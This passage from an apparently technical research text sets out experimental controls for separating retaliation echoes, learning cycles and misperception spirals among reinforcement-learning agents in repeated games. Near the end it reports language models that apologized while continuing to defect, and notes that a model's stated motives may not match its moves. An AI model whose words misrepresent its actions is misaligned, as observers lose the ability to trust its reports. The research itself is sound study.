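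Large networks might also learn punishment better. A table stores each state separately, so what an agent learns about a cut to 1.62 doesn't affect how it treats a cut to 1.58. A network generalizes between similar states, so it could learn something like a rule against undercutting. Sivachandran and Paleja found that their method also substantially lowered prices among agents with small neural networks, but they ran the forced-deviation test only on agents with tables. It is still unknown whether deep learning agents retaliate against price cuts in particular or just price low whenever something unusual happens.

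## Experimental controls that separate learning artifacts from misread intentions

When a log shows two agents harming each other in turn, the cause may be an echo, a cycle produced by continued learning, or a misperception spiral. The ten controls below help distinguish these causes. They start with better record keeping and end with changes to how the agents learn and what they know.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in a pure case: an echo between tit-for-tat players, a learning cycle between memoryless learners, and a spiral between agents that estimate each other's hostility and act on the estimate.

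| Control | Echo | Learning cycle | Misperception spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Align play on exploratory moves | Partner defects in the next round | Almost no change in the next round | Partner defects if the move makes it suspicious enough |
| 2. Vary each agent's exploration separately | Echoes start more or less often, whichever agent explores | Phases gradually get longer or shorter | Conflict depends on how far the real rate is from the rate the partner assumes |
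| 3. Freeze policies, switch exploration off | An echo already under way continues, but no new one starts | Stops | Continues if beliefs still update |
| 4. Remove memory | Stops | Continues | Stops if the agent cannot carry a belief forward |
| 5. Force a single move | One well-timed cooperative move ends it | Very little effect | Ending it takes several moves, and more the longer it has lasted |
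| 6. Compare with random policies | Trained pairs retaliate more than random pairs, if training taught them to | Frozen policies never retaliate | No prediction about beliefs |
| 7. Rematch strangers | Can recur with other reciprocating agents | Recurs only if learning is on | Recurs if the agent distrusts strangers too |
| 8. Compute the best response | Forgiving once would pay | Defecting every round would pay | Play suits the partner the agent believes in, not the real one |
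| 9. Keep exploration private | No new echoes | May stop or change | Exploration starts no new spirals, but other errors can |
| 10. Flag exploratory moves | Stops only if the agents learn to use the flag | No effect | Weakens if the suspicion came from flagged moves |

Few of these controls separate all three explanations. Removing memory, for example, ends both an echo and a spiral, so it can only distinguish a learning cycle from the other two.

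### Finding what set off the conflict

For every move, the experimenter should log the agent's state, its greedy action, the probability of each action and whether a random draw decided the move. The experimenter can then examine what the partner did in the rounds after each exploratory defection. Because exploration is random, each of these defections is a small randomized experiment. They should be compared with rounds in which the same agent was in the same state, also favored cooperation, and did cooperate. Comparing them with all other rounds would mix peaceful phases with hostile ones, which makes even agents that never respond to anything look like retaliators.

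A few dozen exploratory defections are enough to show how strongly one tit-for-tat player responds to another. The memoryless Boltzmann learner in the earlier example responds so weakly that it would take about 33,000 exploratory defections to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Agents may therefore influence each other even when a short log shows no effect.

The ε-greedy rule provides a built-in check on the analysis. Some of its random draws pick the greedy action anyway, and these should have no effect on the partner. If they seem to, there is a mistake in the log or the comparison. Boltzmann exploration offers no such check because it has no separate exploratory draws, so the log can only show how unlikely each move was.

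The experimenter can then vary each agent's exploration rate separately. Between tit-for-tat players, less exploration does not mean less conflict. If one of them stops exploring, mutual cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average instead of ten, but the alternation that follows also lasts twice as long, because only the other agent's slips can now end it. Three rounds in four still contain a defection. An experimenter who measured only the share of rounds with a defection would conclude that exploration had nothing to do with the conflict, when it causes all of it. Measuring the number and length of the echoes reveals the effect of exploration.

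In a retaliation spiral, the exploration rate an agent assumes its partner has matters as much as the partner's real rate. In the earlier example, the agent that assumed peaceful partners almost never defect by accident became nearly certain of hostility after one defection. An experimenter can therefore hold the real rate fixed and vary the assumed one. This control doesn't apply to tit-for-tat players and memoryless learners, because they assume nothing about accidents.

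In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. All the agents used the same neural network and the same exploration temperature. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, most severely when the payoffs strongly favored defection. Because all the agents had the same temperature, the experiment cannot separate the effect of an agent's own exploration from the effect of its neighbors' exploration. The shared network contributed to the collapse, which was consistently milder when Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network.

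Exploration during training affects both what agents learn and how often they take unintended actions, so it is safer to vary exploration first with the policies frozen, and only then during training.

### Freezing the agents and removing their memory

Learning and exploration can be switched off independently, so experimenters should test all four combinations. With learning off and exploration on, tit-for-tat players keep falling into new echoes, while a cycle between memoryless learners stops. With both off, tit-for-tat players indefinitely continue the pattern they were in when frozen, so the experimenter should start the frozen pair from every possible state. A learning cycle should also be frozen at many points, because freezing the pair during a peaceful phase would hide the retaliation.

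If an agent estimates its partner's hostility, a spiral can continue after its policy is frozen because the estimate can still change. A further test is to also hold the estimate at its starting value. The suspicious agent from the earlier example would then keep cooperating, because its starting estimate is too low to make it defect. If a conflict continued anyway, something other than the estimate would be sustaining it.

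Switching exploration off can mislead, because agents adapt to exploration during training. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, studied a task in which a team scores best when the sum of its agents' actions is near a target. When the agents stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes, their performance fell. Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, trained agents on the same task with ε = 0.1, froze them, and replaced some of them with agents that acted at random. The team did best when about 10% of its members were random, because its policies had adapted to the noise in training.

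A conflict that appears when exploration stops may have a similar cause, so frozen agents need testing both at their training level of exploration and at zero. Under Boltzmann exploration, setting the temperature to zero also changes the policy, because it removes a learned tendency to defect some of the time.

There are two ways to remove memory. One is to retrain the agents without the last joint action in their state. This shows whether a cycle can arise without memory, but it produces different agents, which may simply have learned to defect. The other is to keep the trained agents and show them the same history in every round. A tit-for-tat player that always sees mutual cooperation will cooperate, so the retaliation cycle ends.

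Hiding each player's moves separately also helps, because some agents, like the language models that Han and colleagues tested, respond more to their own last move than to their partner's. If a run of defections continues when the partner's moves are hidden but stops when the agent's own moves are hidden, the agent was repeating its own moves.

### Testing frozen policies: an example with four states

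The next four controls are easiest to follow with agents that remember one round. The table shows what two frozen policies play after each of the four joint moves, each written with player A's move first.

| Last round | Two tit-for-tat players play next | Two Pavlov players play next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC |
| CD | DC | DD |
| DC | CD | DD |
| DD | DD | CC |

This is why the tit-for-tat pair has three attractors, while the Pavlov pair has only mutual cooperation, which it reaches from any state within two rounds.

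One forced defection sends a cooperating tit-for-tat pair into an echo of alternating defections, while a Pavlov pair recovers. The experimenter should also force more cooperative moves, because Epivent and Lambin found that price rises set off price wars just as cuts do. In the prisoner's dilemma no move is more generous than cooperation, so this test has to begin during a conflict. Making the player who is about to defect cooperate instead restores mutual cooperation at once, however long the echo has lasted.

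A spiral is harder to stop. By round 9 of the earlier example, the suspicious agent was 96% sure that its peaceful tit-for-tat partner was hostile. Forcing the partner to cooperate twice would lower that estimate to 22%, and the agent would cooperate again. But the cooperation would last only with a third forced move, because otherwise the partner would retaliate for the agent's last defection and the suspicion would build up again. After ten more rounds of mutual defection, stopping the spiral would take 16 forced moves.

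The number of moves needed is therefore useful evidence, but it does not prove that the agent has beliefs about its partner. A program that counted past defections and required some number of cooperative moves for each would behave in much the same way without any such beliefs.

**Random policies.** Policies that have learned nothing can produce the same pattern. With one round of memory there are 256 possible pairs, few enough to count how often this happens. In 142 of them (55%), every starting state leads to the same attractor, so play always returns there after a disturbance. In 64 pairs, mutual cooperation continues once it begins. If A defects once against its policy, 26 of these 64 pairs return to cooperation, and in ten of the 26, B first defects in reply. So among random pairs that can sustain cooperation, about one in six retaliates and then returns to cooperation.

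Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same kind of comparison for pricing agents, where most random pairs also returned to their earlier prices. Untrained agents are another useful baseline, because an agent's behavior may come from the values it started with, as with the leftover punishment rule in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Running the same tests on agents frozen before any training would reveal this.

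**Stranger rematches.** A policy's behavior in one pair may not carry over to another. Two Pavlov players recover quickly from a slip, but a Pavlov player and a tit-for-tat player cycle through DC, CD and DD after one slip and never return to cooperation. Neither agent has changed or learned anything about the other. An experimenter who saw only this match might think that the Pavlov player holds grudges.

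Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned such rematches into a standard measurement. They trained several pairs, changing only the random seed, and then matched every first player with every second player. The scores form a table called a joint policy correlation matrix, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and all other pairs off it. The measure is the proportion of their average score that players lose when matched with players they did not train with.

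In a laser tag game, an agent earns a point each time it hits the other with two beams. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 in total, while agents that had trained separately scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. The loss rose to 63% and 72% on larger maps. In a game of collecting apples, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because that game needs no coordination. When the agents instead trained against a mixture of policies, the losses in laser tag dropped to between 5.5% and 15%.

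A high score can reflect conflict rather than cooperation. In laser tag, agents score only by hitting each other, so the partners' higher scores mean that they hit each other more often than strangers did. Researchers studying conflict should record harmful acts alongside scores in the same table.

Rematching agents with new partners can also put them in states they rarely saw in training, where their moves are largely uninformative. And if an agent is suspicious of one particular partner, rematching resets that suspicion, so a retaliation spiral that disappears afterward may still have come from misread intentions.

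When the partner's policy is frozen, the experimenter can compute the best response to it. For two Pavlov players, this reveals a difference that is not visible in their moves. With the other payoffs fixed at 3, 1 and 0, they recover from a forced defection in the same way whether the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is T = 4 or T = 5.

At T = 4, the defector gains 1 point and loses 2 in the next round, so defection does not increase its total discounted payoff if the discount factor is at least 0.5. At T = 5, defection increases the total at every discount factor below 1. The table shows the total discounted payoffs against a Pavlov partner at a discount factor of 0.9.

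| | Cooperate every round | Defect every round |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| T = 5 | 30.0 | 31.1 |

Cooperation is the best response at T = 4, but permanent defection is the best response at T = 5, so the same retaliation deters a defector only in the first game. This has some practical importance because the most successful pricing algorithms in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* learned Pavlov.

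When two tit-for-tat players are in an alternating echo, either one would earn 14% more by forgiving the other once (calculated with T = 5 and the same discount factor). This fits the earlier finding that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium. An agent that passes up this gain may never have learned the value of forgiving, so its choice does not necessarily mean that it thinks its partner is hostile.

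For an agent with beliefs, the experimenter should compute two best responses, one to the real partner and one to the partner the agent believes it has. The suspicious agent believes its partner defects 90% of the time whatever happens. Against such a partner, defection earns an average of 1.4 points a round and cooperation earns 0.3, so defecting is the best response. But the real partner would copy the agent's moves, so cooperating is better. Ignoring exploration, a return to cooperation is worth 27 points and continued defection is worth 10. A misperception should produce play that makes sense only against the imagined partner. Such play is still indirect evidence, because many different beliefs can justify the same moves.

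### Keeping exploration out of play

Agents can explore without doing anything that their partners see. HolmesParker and colleagues proposed a method called CLEAN, short for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise. Every agent takes its greedy action. It then privately picks another action and calculates how the team would have scored if it had taken that one and everyone else had acted the same. Its reward for the untried action is

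C = G(a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ) − G(a)

where G is the team's score, a is the list of everyone's actions, aᵢ is what the agent did and a′ᵢ is the alternative.

In the task used to test CLEAN, the score for a total of x is x·e^(−(x − 175)²/175²). If the total is 260 and one agent contributed 5, the team scores 205.4. Without that agent's contribution, the total would have been 255 and the score 206.9. The agent therefore assigns a reward of about 1.5 to contributing zero without trying it, so the other agents don't have to cope with an experiment. With 1,000 agents, CLEAN came close to the best possible performance and did five times as well as the next best method.

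Calculating exact CLEAN rewards requires each agent to know the scoring formula and what every other agent did. Colby and colleagues replaced the formula with an estimate that each agent learns from its own actions and the announced team score. Agents using the estimate achieved up to 95% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards with 99% less information.

In a retaliation experiment, private exploration eliminates the exploratory defections that start retaliation cycles. If the agents still fall into conflict from a peaceful start, exploratory moves cannot be the trigger. But CLEAN is for teams with a common goal, and it can go badly wrong in a prisoner's dilemma. Defection would have earned a higher reward against any move the partner has just made, and the calculation leaves out the retaliation that would have followed, so agents may learn to defect because of the control. Adding the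 value of the next state helps only if the agents know that value, and two agents that cooperate without exploring never visit the states that follow a defection.

*Learning through Probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018) separates exploration from the final matches while still letting agents learn how a partner responds. Each agent has a probe and a player. The probes try out actions against each other and keep learning as they do, so their experience includes how an opponent changes after being exploited. The players train on that experience and then meet in the matches. Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, because the method also changes the learning process, it cannot show what ordinary Q-learners would have done without their exploratory slips.

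### Telling the partner which moves were exploratory

If misread exploration causes a conflict, labeling the exploratory moves should prevent it. To test this, the program running the game flags every move that departs from the agent's greedy action and shows the partner the flag together with the move. This control follows from the definitions of exploration and misperception, but for learning agents it is still largely a proposal.

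The flag is informative only if the agents can use it. A frozen tit-for-tat player ignores it, so an unchanged echo is not evidence about beliefs. A Q-learner needs the flags in its state, which raises the number of states from 4 to 16 and the number of Q-values from 8 to 32. It also needs time to learn what the flags mean. Retrained agents might learn to excuse flagged defections, which would end the echoes even though no agent had misread anything. A drop in conflict is therefore consistent with both an echo and a spiral. For agents that already act on beliefs, adding the flag without retraining is more revealing.

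Even then, the result depends on when the agent is told. Suppose the experimenter waits until round 9 of the suspicious agent's conflict to tell it that the partner's first defection was exploratory. If the agent discards that move as evidence, its estimate of hostility falls from 96% to 59%, but it keeps defecting. It would have stopped if it had been told after round 7. By round 9, its misreading of the partner's later replies is enough to sustain the conflict, so a late disclosure that fails to stop the defection does not rule out a spiral.

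The program, rather than the agent, must set the flag. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people announce their intended moves in a noisy repeated game. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The announcements increased cooperation when cooperating was highly rewarding and reduced it when it was not.

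Exploration must not affect the flag either. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies learning algorithms that send messages to a receiver. A receiver who knows that the sender experiments with its messages treats all of them with caution, and enough exploration prevents the algorithm from settling on full honesty even when both sides would benefit. In the hostility example, suppose the flag is wrong 5% of the time. An accidental defection that arrives without its flag then makes the agent 97% sure that its partner is hostile, compared with 67% if there were no flags. With an unreliable flag, the agent misreads fewer accidents, but each misreading is much more damaging.

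Weng and Lee tested something similar with learning agents by adding the level of exploration and the progress of training to each agent's observations. This significantly delayed the collapse of cooperation and partly reversed it in some settings. However, the added information covered the general level of exploration and did not identify which moves were exploratory.

*It's the thought that counts* used the full design with human players. The computer reversed one move in eight, and some subjects could see what their partner had meant to do. The table shows how often subjects cooperated.

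| | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward for cooperation | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| High reward for cooperation | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Most subjects who could see their partner's intention responded to it, but about 15% of those in the low-reward game used a strategy of treating known accidents as defections. Conflict can therefore continue even when everyone knows which defections were accidental.

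Showing intentions changes both what players believe about each other and which strategies benefit them, so the rise from 32% to 60% is also not a clean measure of misperception. In the low-reward game with hidden intentions, permanent defection is the only equilibrium because hidden errors make it too hard to deter cheating. Players could therefore defect there without misjudging anybody.

### How long to run and what to count

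An apparently stable outcome may be temporary. Memoryless learners can cooperate for two million rounds and then begin to oscillate. Some of these runs seem to have converged in Goll and colleagues' plots of the first 100,000 rounds. No fixed run length is safe for every setting. It helps to continue a few runs for ten times as long as the rest and to check whether the Q-values are still drifting, including those of actions the agents rarely take.

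The experimenter should also report how many times each agent updated the value of each action in each state. Reducing the weight of the starting value to 1% takes 44 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 and 459 at a learning rate of 0.01. With fewer updates, a forced-deviation test partly measures the starting values. In the pricing experiments of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, estimates away from the agents' usual prices kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of samples.

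The training run is the unit of evidence about what an algorithm learns. A thousand forced deviations on one trained pair describe that pair precisely but provide little evidence about what the algorithm usually learns. If all of five independent runs show retaliation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of runs would. With twenty out of twenty, that lower bound rises to 86%. Rematching agents across runs does not add independent runs. Ten trained pairs fill a table with 100 entries, but those entries still come from only ten runs. Similarly, many games with one language model are evidence about that model and its prompt.

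### Controlling too much

Applying every control at once would probably end the conflict but reveal little about its cause. A spiral of retaliation requires ambiguous acts, and two peaceful agents have nothing to misread if nobody explores, every agent sees every move correctly, and a flag gives the reason for every departure. They would stay at peace even if they were ready to suspect the worst after one unexplained defection, so their peace under these conditions does not show that an earlier conflict was a learning artifact.

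A better control is to freeze both agents' policies, turn off exploration, confirm that the pair cooperates, and then force one agent to defect once. In a randomly chosen half of the trials, the experimenter tells the partner that the move was forced. Tit-for-tat agents will fall into the same cycle of alternating retaliation whether or not they are told, but agents that judge intentions should retaliate for longer when they are not.

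This comparison preserves the ambiguity in half the trials and keeps everything else the same. It still requires agents that understand the explanation. It can also miss a spiral that starts only after several accidents in a row or from a perception error, so the experimenter should vary the number and type of errors.

### Evidence that an agent misjudged its partner

Showing that a misperception caused the retaliation requires measuring an agent's belief about its partner, finding that the belief is wrong, and showing that correcting it changes the agent's behavior. Ruling out an echo and a learning cycle is not enough, because the agents may have correct beliefs and good reasons to fight, like the firms in Green and Porter's price wars.

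The measurement has to come before the partner's next move, and it should elicit a prediction the experimenter can check. For example, the agent can estimate how likely its partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates, and how likely after the agent defects. For a tit-for-tat partner that slips in 5% of rounds, the correct estimates are 95% and 5%. An agent that estimates 10% for both is treating its partner as hostile regardless of what the agent does. If both estimates are correct, the agent has recognized that the partner is only retaliating. With frozen policies, the experimenter can find the true probabilities by running the partner from each state.

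An agent's statements about its motives are much weaker evidence. In *From Apology to Action*, Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologized after being exploited and then continued to defect even when its opponent cooperated. The paper describes such cases as mismatches between words and behavior and does not call them deception. Similarly, when a model says it defected because it distrusts its partner, the distrust may not have influenced the move.

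Correcting an agent's mistaken belief about its partner tests whether that belief sustained the conflict. The experimenter tells the agent the truth about its partner in a random half of the conflicts, and gives it a true but irrelevant statement of the same length in the other half. If the belief sustained the conflict, the corrected agents should defect less than the others.

With language models, praise for the partner may act as a hint to cooperate. Experimenters can check this by telling the model, in separate games where it is true, that its partner will cooperate whatever happens. A model optimizing for its own score should then defect more. If the model cooperates more after any praise for its partner, the correction probably worked through its tone.

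The suspicious agent in the running example would pass the test. After round 9 it has a measurable false belief, a 96% estimated chance that its peaceful partner is hostile. Suppose the experimenter tells the agent that the partner's first defection was exploratory and that the later ones were replies to the agent's own defections. When the agent recalculates, its estimate drops almost to zero, and it cooperates in the next round. The partner retaliates once more for the agent's last defection, but the agent recognizes this as a reply, and both cooperate from then on.
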